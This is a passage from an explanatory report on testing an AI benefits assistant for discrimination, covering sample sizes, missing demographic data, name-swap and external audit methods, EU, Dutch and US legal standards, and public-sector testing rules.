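| 0.5% | 780 | 156,000 | nearly 8 years |

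For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the provider will probably have retired the model before the office has enough cases. The data will then cover several models, and a gap in one of them may disappear in the average. The office could test sooner, but only for large gaps. A group with a 0.5% share provides 100 cases a year, enough to detect a gap of about 14 points with the same reliability.

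People who belong to several groups are the hardest to protect in this way. If 5% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority and 10% are disabled, and the two are unrelated, disabled people from that minority make up only 0.5% of applicants. Comparing larger groups instead can hide a gap. Suppose the assistant approves women from the minority 10 points less often than everyone else. The gap between all women and all men is then only half a point, because only 5% of the women belong to the minority. Merging several minorities into one category can also hide gaps, or cancel them out if they run in opposite directions.

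Comparing error rates between groups takes more data than comparing approval rates. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts income. Testing whether it recognised high earners equally well in both groups took about 1.6 times as many cases as comparing how often it predicted a high income for each group.

The totals in the table apply when the office takes cases as they arrive. If caseworkers check a sample of summaries by hand, they can instead pick about as many from the minority as from the majority. They then need about 3,060 cases instead of 16,300, provided that the minority has enough applicants to choose from. The office can also write as many matched pairs as it likes, whatever the group's size. For very small groups, matched pairs and careful reading of individual files are likely to reveal more than approval rates.

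### When the office does not know who belongs to which group

A benefits office usually knows applicants' age and often their sex. It may have no record of their ethnic origin or religion, and may know about a disability only when it affects the payment. Singh and colleagues name missing data and errors in group membership as problems that their method still has to address. The office has four main ways to fill the gap:

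| Method | Main source of error | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | People who answer may differ from those who don't | Low if the answers are optional and kept apart from the case file |
| Linking to other official records | Old or inconsistent categories, and people missing from the other records | High, because it combines details that people gave for different purposes |
| Inference from names or postcodes | Wrong labels, and no useful information about disability | The office assigns people an ethnic origin without asking them |
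| Trusted third party | The same errors as in the data it holds | Lower for the office, but the third party can see both group and outcome |

Surveys can be badly misleading if people answer after they learn the decision. Suppose the approval rate is 60% for the majority and 55% for the minority. Half of the majority answer, whether approved or refused. In the minority, half of the approved applicants answer, but only 30% of the refused applicants do. The survey will then show a 67% approval rate for the minority, and the majority will seem disadvantaged. The office can reduce this error by surveying people when they apply, on a separate form that neither the assistant nor the caseworker sees.

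Software can estimate the probability of each ethnic origin for an applicant by combining their surname with census figures for their neighbourhood. Labelling people incorrectly usually shrinks the measured gap between groups. For example, suppose the true approval rates are 60% for the majority and 55% for the minority, and that 95% of the people labelled as majority and 70% of those labelled as minority really belong to those groups. If the errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured rates will be 59.75% and 56.5%, a gap of 3.25 points instead of 5. Detecting the smaller gap takes more than twice as many cases. Errors can also exaggerate a gap, for example if the assistant treats people with distinctive minority names worse than other members of the same minority.

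A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, could hold the group data and receive the decisions under coded reference numbers. It would return only group-level figures, such as each group's approval rate. These agencies often withhold very small counts so that nobody can identify an individual, but this removes the smallest groups from the results.

European law restricts all four methods. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other traits, unless an exception applies. Most data on disability count as health data, but the article does not cover sex or age. The exceptions include explicit consent, a substantial public interest set out in law, and statistical work with a legal basis. A benefits office cannot easily rely on consent, because people who urgently need money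 may not feel free to refuse. Guessing a person's traits from other data does not avoid the rule, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2022 Lithuanian case that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives this permission to providers, but the benefits office is normally a deployer. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the permission to deployers, so an office should check the wording in force before relying on it. In the United Kingdom, the Data Protection Act 2018 allows the use of several kinds of sensitive data to monitor equal treatment, but not to make decisions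 about the individuals concerned.

### Replaying real requests under different names

If the office doesn't know applicants' groups, it can still take real requests and change the names. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT, whose memory feature can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took 1.1 million requests, mostly from late 2023, and generated new answers under names that suggested different genders and races. They used only the first message of each chat, since a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

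GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs and judged whether the difference matched a harmful stereotype, such as steering Mary towards nursing and John towards medicine. It labelled almost every difference as harmful when told which answer went to which group, so Eloundou and colleagues hid this information.

Eloundou and colleagues also had to allow for chance. Suppose a model suggests an engineering project half the time and a teaching project half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman teaching, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, it will be the other way round. They subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this case.

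For all six models, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of ordinary requests. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and it exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, was asked to write a story. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. These models are now two or more years old, so the figures do not describe current models.

The results for race were less certain than those for gender. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average ratings of crowd workers recruited online was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but 0.67 for stereotypes about black people, 0.75 for Asian people and 0.34 for Hispanic people. Judges from two other model families did not agree with people substantially better overall. Like other name-swap tests, the study does not capture differences in how groups write and what they ask about.

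Outsiders can't reproduce the study because the conversations are private, but they can apply its method to public collections of chats. Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions needed to imitate how ChatGPT handles user profiles.

OpenAI still uses a smaller successor, described in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6. It consists of more than 600 difficult requests in which the user gives a typically male or female name. The test does not cover race. The requests are ones on which GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, often showed bias, and GPT-4o is still the judge, so the set may miss stereotypes that only newer models produce. OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use, because it considers the requests about ten times harder than usual. A fixed set like this makes it easy to compare models, but it no longer measures what happens in real conversations.

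The benefits office can apply the original method to questions people have sent to its chatbot, and to closed applications with the personal details replaced.

### Audits from outside

Journalists, researchers and advocacy groups may look for problems that the office has overlooked or would prefer not to find. They usually have to pay for each request to a model, and many have small budgets. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to get more information from each request. The auditor starts with a large collection of texts and sends a few to the system. The auditor then trains two small models to imitate the system's answers, one with the largest gap between groups that fits the answers so far and the other with the smallest. Next, the auditor sends the texts on which the two models disagree most, and repeats the process until the two models' estimates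 of the gap are close.

Hartmann and colleagues first tried this on a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately made biased. They needed 144 requests to estimate the gap between groups to within 0.02, on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1. Ordinary sampling with fixed shares from each group took 5,956, or about 41 times as many. That figure is imprecise because the 95% interval for ordinary sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652. In the second test, which used GPT-4.1 mini to match short biographies with occupations, the method needed 340 requests instead of 1,748, or about a fifth as many.

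The second result is probably closer to what an auditor can expect from a commercial model. Even there, the true gaps were only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. The method also needs a numerical score from the system, a lot of computing power, and thousands of texts with known correct answers and group labels. An outside tester of a benefits assistant would rarely have such texts.

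Members of the public can help decide which findings deserve attention. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities and political views, and make everyday choices such as whether to fill in the census online or on paper. They found 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. For example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, in 39.9% of relevant choices, compared with 57.4% for white, black and Asian characters. If a personal AI agent made the same assumption about a real user, it might phone an office instead of submitting a form, and leave the user with less evidence for an appeal.

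The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is, because Alexander and colleagues searched for differences, rewrote situations that produced none, and did not correct for the repeated attempts. They also stated each character's identity, while a real agent might have to infer it. But in a subset of 306 cases, two other recent models reproduced GPT-5.4's order of the groups more than 90% of the time, so the differences were not limited to GPT-5.4.

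Alexander and colleagues then showed these 306 cases in pairs to 500 people in the United States, who made 8,010 choices about which case more urgently needed a review. People who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Taken together, their choices still singled out 36 cases as more urgent and 34 as less urgent, while random choices would have singled out about 17 in total. People gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases in which every member of a group chose the same thing.

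Participants also tended to overlook stereotypes that they believed. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another found it realistic. A benefits office could use a public panel to find problems that its staff have missed, but a low ranking from the panel would be a poor reason to dismiss a complaint.

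Outsiders' access determines what they can discover. To test the benefits assistant, they need a copy of the whole system, including its instructions and documents. The copy must accept many invented applications without creating real claims. Testers also need the version of each component, a record of changes, and permission to publish their findings. With approval rates for each group, they could compare their test results with real decisions. The office can supply these figures as totals without handing over personal files.

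*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that deployers responsibly disclose information about their users and how they personalise the system. It also recommends that providers disclose who they supply, or at least enough for outside researchers to study how development decisions affect fairness.

Even with good access, an audit that finds no fault proves less than one that finds a fault. Zhou and colleagues show that passing an audit certifies a system as sound for every sizeable group only if the auditor's method would eventually find any failure that exists. Few outside testers could guarantee that their method would do this for a system that handles long files from many kinds of applicants.

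## Does a measured gap between groups prove unlawful discrimination?

A measured gap is evidence of discrimination, but not proof. In the test of 1,000 pairs, the benefits office's assistant recommended payment for 62% of applications under majority names and 59% of the same applications under minority names. A result this uneven would rarely occur by chance. A judge would still have to decide who was worse off, compared with whom, and whether the office had a good enough reason.

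### How a court or equality body reasons

A claim of direct discrimination needs a comparison with someone in a similar situation. A matched-pair test provides one by changing only the applicant's name. A reliable gap is therefore serious evidence of direct discrimination, and where the law allows no general defence, the office could not justify the gap on grounds of efficiency or cost.

The gap still does not show whether the assistant discriminated against any one applicant. The assistant refused 410 applications under the minority name, but it refused 340 of those under the majority name too, so the name made no difference for about five in six refused applicants. A claimant would need evidence about her own file, such as the results of running it through the assistant several times under another name.

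In a claim of indirect discrimination, the claimant has to show that a rule, such as the rent-receipt instruction, puts her group at a particular disadvantage, but not that the assistant reacted to a name. Under the EU's equality directives, if a claimant establishes facts that suggest direct or indirect discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the other side. Statistics are one way to establish such facts.

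The office can then try to justify the rule. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, sets out the steps. First, the rule must have a legitimate aim, which the receipt rule does because it is meant to prevent false claims. The rule must also be suitable, so the office needs evidence that it works, for example that the applications it flags turn out to be false more often than those in a random sample.

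Next, the rule has to be necessary, meaning that no milder rule would do. Weerts notes that an alternative can count as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well. If landlords' letters stop nearly as many false claims as receipts do, the receipt rule would probably fail this test. Finally, the benefit has to be in reasonable proportion to the harm. Statistics can help assess suitability and necessity, but they can't determine how many people in real hardship an office may turn away to prevent a given amount of fraud.

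### Outcome rates, error rates and the impact ratio

The simplest comparison uses each group's approval rate:

approval rate = applicants recommended for payment ÷ all applicants in the group

Outcome rates are equal if this figure is the same for every group, a condition that computer scientists call demographic parity. The impact ratio expresses how far a group falls short:

impact ratio = the group's approval rate ÷ the most favoured group's approval rate

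Neither figure takes account of who was entitled to the payment. Error rates do:

wrongful refusal rate = eligible applicants refused ÷ all eligible applicants

wrongful approval rate = ineligible applicants approved ÷ all ineligible applicants

Error rates are equal if every group has the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate.

The two kinds of measure can give different impressions of the same system. In an example from Weerts, a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women for inspection. Among people who have broken no rule, it selects 10% of the men and 10% of the women, so innocent men and women run the same risk even though the tool selects men twice as often overall. Among people who have broken a rule, it selects 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Together, these figures imply that 60% of all the men and 25% of all the women have broken a rule.

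### Why equal outcomes and equal errors conflict

Imagine that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for hardship payments, and that 700 in the majority and 500 in the minority are eligible. The assistant makes mistakes equally often in both groups, wrongly refusing 10% of eligible applicants and wrongly approving 20% of ineligible ones:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 700 | 500 |
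| Eligible and approved | 630 | 450 |
| Ineligible and approved | 60 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 69% | 55% |

The approval rates differ by 14 points even though the error rates are equal. To close the gap without refusing more of the majority, the assistant would have to approve another 140 people in the minority. It refused only 50 eligible people in that group, so at least 90 of the extra approvals would go to people who do not qualify. The wrongful approval rate for the minority would rise from 20% to at least 38%.

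The same thing happens with other numbers. If *e* is the eligible share of a group, *r* the wrongful refusal rate and *w* the wrongful approval rate, then

approval rate = *e* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

When both groups have the same *r* and *w*, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

gap = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) × (1 − *r* − *w*).

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The gap is zero only if the groups are equally eligible or if *r* and *w* add up to 1. If they add up to 1, the assistant approves ineligible people as often as eligible ones, which makes it useless.

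Error rates can also differ between groups when a system scores each applicant and approves everyone above the same cut-off. Weerts explains that the group with a higher proportion of eligible applicants will tend to have a higher rate of wrongful approvals among its ineligible applicants and a lower rate of wrongful refusals among its eligible ones.

Matched pairs avoid this conflict because both versions of an application have the same true eligibility. The conflict arises when the office compares real applicants, whose true eligibility it may not know. Its records contain only the caseworkers' decisions, which the assistant influenced. Fraud investigators have a similar problem, since they know who committed fraud only among the people they chose to investigate. To estimate error rates reliably, the office would need caseworkers to decide a random sample of approved and refused applications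 again, without seeing the assistant's output.

Even then, the definition of eligibility can contain a discriminatory rule. If "eligible" means having twelve months of receipts, refusing a refugee who lacks them counts as correct, and the error rates look perfect.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical threshold comes from the United States. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the comparison group. The rule belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. For the benefits office's matched-pair test, the impact ratio is

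59% ÷ 62% ≈ 0.95,

so the assistant passes comfortably. Yet the p-value was 0.004, which is strong evidence that the names affected the recommendations. The assistant would fail the four-fifths rule only if approvals under minority names fell below 49.6%. An office that relied on the rule could therefore accept up to 1,240 fewer recommendations for payment among every 10,000 minority applicants.

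The opposite can happen in a small sample. If the assistant approves four of five majority applicants and three of five minority applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the assistant fails the test, although the difference is only one person.

The result also depends on which outcome the office counts. With approval rates of 98% and 96%, the impact ratio is 0.98. But the refusal rates are 2% and 4%, so the assistant refuses the minority twice as often. A data professional Weerts interviewed raised a similar worry, that selection rates of 0.25 and 0.30 can be reported as a difference of 5 percentage points or of 20%.

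Statistical significance is also a poor legal threshold, because it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. With thousands of cases, even a difference of 0.001 in selection rates can be significant, while a serious gap affecting a small group may not be. Weerts considers the four-fifths rule irrelevant in the Netherlands and adds that even in the United States it cannot prove or disprove discrimination on its own. For the benefits office, the ratio of 0.95 would not defeat a direct discrimination claim by an applicant who could show that she was refused because of her name. A much lower ratio could still be lawful if it resulted from a neutral rule that was justified.

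### Where fairness measures match the legal test

The Institute asked Weerts which quantitative methods are common for measuring and preventing discrimination by algorithms, how far they overlap with the legal test, and how developers use them. She reviewed the research and interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. The study covers algorithms that select or categorise people and leaves out generative AI, so its conclusions apply more directly to the assistant's recommendations than to the assistant's summaries.

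Weerts finds that both approaches are based on comparing outcomes between groups. Comparing people who are alike in some relevant respect comes closest to the EU's test for indirect discrimination. In one of her examples, a recruitment tool selects 60% of men and 33% of women. It selects 80% of both men and women with a lot of experience, but 40% of men and 30% of women with little. Experience explains most of the overall gap, but the 10-point gap among applicants with little experience needs another explanation.

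Explaining a gap is different from justifying it. The employer would still have to show that the job requires the experience. If the benefits office compared only applicants without rent receipts, it might find that refugees did as well as everyone else. That would confirm that the receipt rule causes the disadvantage, but the office would still have to defend the rule.

The match also depends on choosing the right comparison group. To test whether fraud checks on small businesses in one sector disadvantage owners of a particular origin, Weerts would use other businesses in that sector as the comparison group, because the Dutch population as a whole is in a different situation. For a benefit, applicants may be the wrong comparison group if a chatbot has discouraged some people from applying. The office could then compare the people who receive the benefit with a survey estimate of those who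 qualify for it.

Some popular measures are poorly suited to the legal test. Calibration, for example, describes whether people with a risk score of 0.3 turn out to be at fault 30% of the time. It helps find the cause of a problem but does not show who gets selected. The law also defines disadvantage broadly, so being singled out for an inspection counts even if it leads to no penalty.

No measure can settle whether a criterion is relevant enough to use. Weerts gives the example of treating cash payments as a sign of fraud. Some people consider this proportionate, while others think the link is too weak because there are many honest reasons to use cash. She also thinks a difference caused by a complex self-learning algorithm is hard, perhaps impossible, to justify, because nobody can explain why the part that causes it is relevant and indispensable. This risk is greatest with images and text.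 She did not study generative AI, but her argument seems at least as strong for a language model that reads whole case files.

In *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*, the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) gives practical advice based on the study. It recommends a team with at least a lawyer, a data scientist and an expert in the field. The team should describe the disadvantage in plain language before choosing a measure, then decide which characteristics to examine and which groups to compare. The Institute says no threshold applies in general, so the team has to work through the questions of justification in each case. If an algorithm selects a protected group too often without justification and nobody can find a way to prevent this, the organisation may not use the algorithm.

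When the statistics are uncertain, the Institute advises leaving out the doubtful variable. That is a sensible precaution for a tool with a list of variables, though Weerts warns that a self-learning algorithm can often reproduce the same pattern from the remaining ones. The advice is harder to follow with a language model, which has no such list. The benefits office could remove an instruction or hide part of a file, but it would have to test whether the gap had closed.

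### The case for a fixed threshold

Under a case-by-case approach, an office can't know in advance whether its assistant is lawful, and two offices with identical results may reach different conclusions. The Institute acknowledges that Dutch courts have no uniform method for measuring differences between groups. Several of the data professionals in the study wanted firmer guidance, including on small samples and large numbers of comparisons. Some felt that their organisations left them to make judgements about proportionality that weren't their responsibility.

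A fixed numerical threshold would tell developers what to aim for and let a regulator check hundreds of systems without arguing about each one. Software could also automatically block an update that crossed the threshold, which it cannot do with a standard such as "reasonable proportion". A threshold is also harder for a manager to weaken than a general duty to be fair.

But somebody still has to choose the threshold, the measure and the groups. Xenidis lists fairness measures and thresholds among the design choices that can themselves reflect bias. An office free to make these choices could merge two minorities, or count approvals when the harm lies in refusals, until the result passes. An office may also stop looking for a less harmful rule once the gap is below the threshold.

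Thresholds are therefore more useful for flagging possible discrimination than for deciding whether the law was broken. The benefits office can use its 4-point limit to decide when to suspend the assistant, but staying below the limit should not make the office immune from a claim.

### The American dispute over disparate impact

In the United States, the federal government now largely rejects the idea that a disparity can be unlawful without discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court accepted that idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

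In 1991, Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and consistent with "business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

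In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts. The Department of Justice went further in December 2025, repealing parts of its rules under Title VI, which forbids race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Education Department followed in July 2026 and, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), will treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also given up disparate impact cases. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency says such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies take decisions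 based on race.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is the fullest statement of the government's position. The Office, part of the Department of Justice, wrote the opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, and that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that a Connecticut fire department violated Title VII by discarding the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

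The Office treats disparate impact as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and ordinary selection procedures count as job-related unless the claimant shows otherwise. The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and cannot rely on an alternative that is less effective or more expensive. This limit on alternatives is stricter than the approach Weerts describes for the Netherlands.

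A group of former EEOC leaders published a reply on 1 July 2026, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never covered only intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also say the Office offers no evidence that the established rule pushes employers into race-based decisions, and that the Office relies on an opinion in *Ricci* that only one justice signed.

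They are also concerned about AI. One of the group, the former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can explain. A rule that requires proof of intent would be hard to apply to such a rejection.

The former officials have the better argument on the statute's wording, since "necessity" normally means more than convenience. The constitutional question is more open: the Supreme Court left it undecided in *Ricci*, and in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) it limited a comparable rule in voting law to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

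For now, the opinion changes enforcement more than the law. As Husch Blackwell points out, it does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, and private claimants and state agencies can still bring cases. But the EEOC has voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in October in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

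### What the dispute changes for a tester

Title VII covers the staff of an American benefits office, but applicants for federally funded benefits bring discrimination claims under Title VI. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies. Where an agency has repealed those regulations, applicants need evidence of intent or a state law that protects them.

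The tester should still measure unequal outcomes, because state laws, Title VII and the laws of other countries continue to prohibit unjustified ones. But reporting an overall gap is no longer enough. The tester should also identify the practice that causes it by running the same files with and without each suspect instruction. If removing the receipt rule raises approvals for refugees from 48% to 58% and barely changes them for anyone else, the office knows which rule it has to defend. A court could use the same result to decide whether the rule caused the disadvantage.

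The tester should then try alternatives, such as accepting a landlord's letter, and record exactly how much each one changes the gap, the cost and the number of false claims that get through. The exact figures matter because a slightly less effective alternative might defeat the receipt rule in the Netherlands but not under the Office of Legal Counsel's proposed reading.

Matched-pair tests matter more where claimants have to prove intent. The Office accepts that statistics can support an inference of intentional discrimination. Software has no motives, and it is unclear how courts will treat an employer whose tool reacts to names when nobody planned it. An employer who sees the test results and keeps using the tool will probably find it harder to deny intent.

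The Office also says that the law protects majority and minority groups equally, so a gap in favour of women or black candidates could lead to a claim too. Approving more people because of their race is not a safe way to close a gap, since that may itself be direct discrimination. Changing the rule that caused the gap, for a reason that applies to every applicant, is easier to defend.

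## What testing do governments require of public bodies?

Governments increasingly require public bodies to check their AI systems for discrimination. A public body typically has to assess the risks, run some tests, monitor the results and keep records, but it chooses the tests and decides how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The rules differ most in which systems they cover and whether anyone outside the organisation has to check the work.

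### Binding rules, guidance and the versions in force

In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. The April 2023 version required bias tests, scheduled monitoring and expert review. Departments must now follow the latest amended version, which took effect on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendment made senior officials more accountable and enhanced testing and monitoring. Canada's guide on generative AI, first published in 2023 and revised in February 2024, is not binding, but it advises staff to make sure that generated content does not include or amplify bias.

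US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put its safeguards in place. It creates no rights for the public, so a refused applicant cannot sue an agency merely for skipping a test.

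In Great Britain, the binding rule is the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. It requires public authorities, in everything they do, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, but it does not mention AI. *AI Insights* lists "required" evaluations for language models, but it is guidance, so they are not legally binding.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for the benefits office have not yet begun. The Act treats systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly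 before that deadline.

The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in 2024. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. It binds only states that ratify it. New Zealand's guidance for public servants advises them to check generated content with experts and affected communities, but does not require testing.

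The binding instruments compare as follows:

| | What triggers the duty | Before deployment | After deployment | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive (2023 text) | A system makes or assists an administrative decision | Impact assessment and bias tests | Scheduled monitoring of outcomes | Outside experts, except at the lowest impact level |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Testing and impact assessment | Ongoing monitoring and periodic human review | A reviewer inside the agency |
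| British equality duty | Any public function | Reasonable enquiries about possible discrimination | The duty continues | Courts and the equality regulator |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The use is on the high-risk list | Tests by the provider and a rights assessment by the public body | Monitoring by both | Usually the provider itself, then national authorities |
| Council of Europe convention | A public authority's use of AI could affect rights | Risk assessment, with testing where appropriate | Repeated assessment and monitoring | An independent oversight mechanism in each state |

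### Which systems the rules cover

The assistant would probably fall under any of these rules because it makes recommendations. If the benefits office switched off the recommendations and kept only the summaries, the office's duties would depend on the country.

Under M-25-21, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights or access to government services. Agencies must presume that AI used to decide requests for critical benefits is high-impact, even if a person reviews every case. But an agency can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why the output is not a principal basis for the decision. It could plausibly argue this about an AI-generated summary.

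OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to report collectively on tools that summarise long reports or write first drafts, unless a particular use is high-impact. This makes an individual tool easy to overlook. Yet a summary can lead to a refusal even if it doesn't recommend one, for example by leaving out an applicant's taxi trips to dialysis.

Canada's directive is broader on this point. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" a decision-maker's judgement, including in a related assessment of a client, so a tool that summarises applications is more likely to fall under it. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people, which a tool that assesses applicants' finances may well do. The British duty has no technical threshold, but courts expect more effort where the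 possible harm is greater.

M-25-21 also exempts pilot programmes from its minimum safeguards if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer approves them. Agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. Even a small pilot can harm people, for example if an applicant is wrongly refused money.

### What a public body must do before deployment

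The leading British case concerns facial recognition, but its reasoning applies to any AI system that a public body buys. South Wales Police trialled software that compared faces in Cardiff crowds with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face it had probably scanned, challenged the trial in court. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the equality duty because it had never tried to find out, directly or through independent verification, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or gender bias.

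The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable, but held that the police still had their own duty, which they could not delegate. The judges also held that having an officer check each match before acting on it was not enough, since people make mistakes too.

In the force's figures for a set of 290 alerts, 66% of the alerts for men and 82% of those for women were false. But the police had deleted the data of everyone the software had not matched, so nobody knew the make-up of the crowds it had scanned. The court found that the force had breached its duty by failing to make reasonable enquiries, but did not find that the software was biased.

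A model provider's refusal to share its data is therefore a reason for the benefits office to test the assistant from the outside. M-25-21 expressly requires an agency that cannot see the code, model or data to use another method, such as sending the system inputs and observing the outputs. The agency may also give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Sending the vendor the only copy of a test is risky, though, because the vendor could tune the model to it. Vought encourages agencies to ensure that vendors do not train on test data.

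An American agency must also complete an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with the existing process and considers the effects on civil rights. The assessment must describe any planned measures against unlawful discrimination. The memorandum does not require a matched-pair test or any other specific test for bias.

Canada's directive is more explicit. The 2023 text requires departments to have processes for testing both the data and the model for "unintended biases" before launch, whatever the system's impact level. Departments must also publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels based on how serious and reversible its effects are. For systems above the lowest level, they must analyse how the effects could differ by gender and other characteristics.

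Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must identify risks to fundamental rights, examine the data for bias, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, but this does not itself require the body to run a bias test. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, and what staff will do if something goes wrong. The body can rely on an earlier assessment in a similar case, including one by the provider.

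A public body can be both provider and deployer. If the benefits office builds its assistant on a general-purpose model and puts it into service under its own name, it will probably count as the provider of the finished system and have to do the provider's testing too. The company that supplied the model has its own duties, but it has not tested the office's instructions, documents or decisions.

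The British guidance comes closest to a test plan. It sets a starting level of risk according to how an organisation uses the model, and raises it by one step for sensitive content. Each level adds evaluations to those below it:

| Risk level | Example | Main evaluations added |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal code assistant | Bias check before deployment; monitoring of user feedback |
| Medium | Tool whose output reaches external users | BBQ questions; scores for gendered and stereotyped words; monthly automated tests; periodic manual review |
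| High | Public chatbot or job screening | Tests specific to the field and to combinations of characteristics; diverse human raters; continuous monitoring; compliance audit |
| Critical | Loan decisions based on people's finances | Real-time monitoring; deliberate attempts to make the system fail; drift analysis; monthly external audit |

The high level also requires a set of matched-pair tests. The medium level is weaker than it looks, because a word score that compares male and female terms does not measure bias related to disability or ethnic origin. A good BBQ score also did not predict fair summaries in the tests by Mekky and colleagues.

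*AI Insights* recommends blocking any release that exceeds the organisation's bias threshold, even if it improves the system in other ways. The organisation should record why it chose the threshold and who approved it. This would prevent a manager from quietly relaxing the threshold after a bad result, but the organisation could still set a lenient one at the start.

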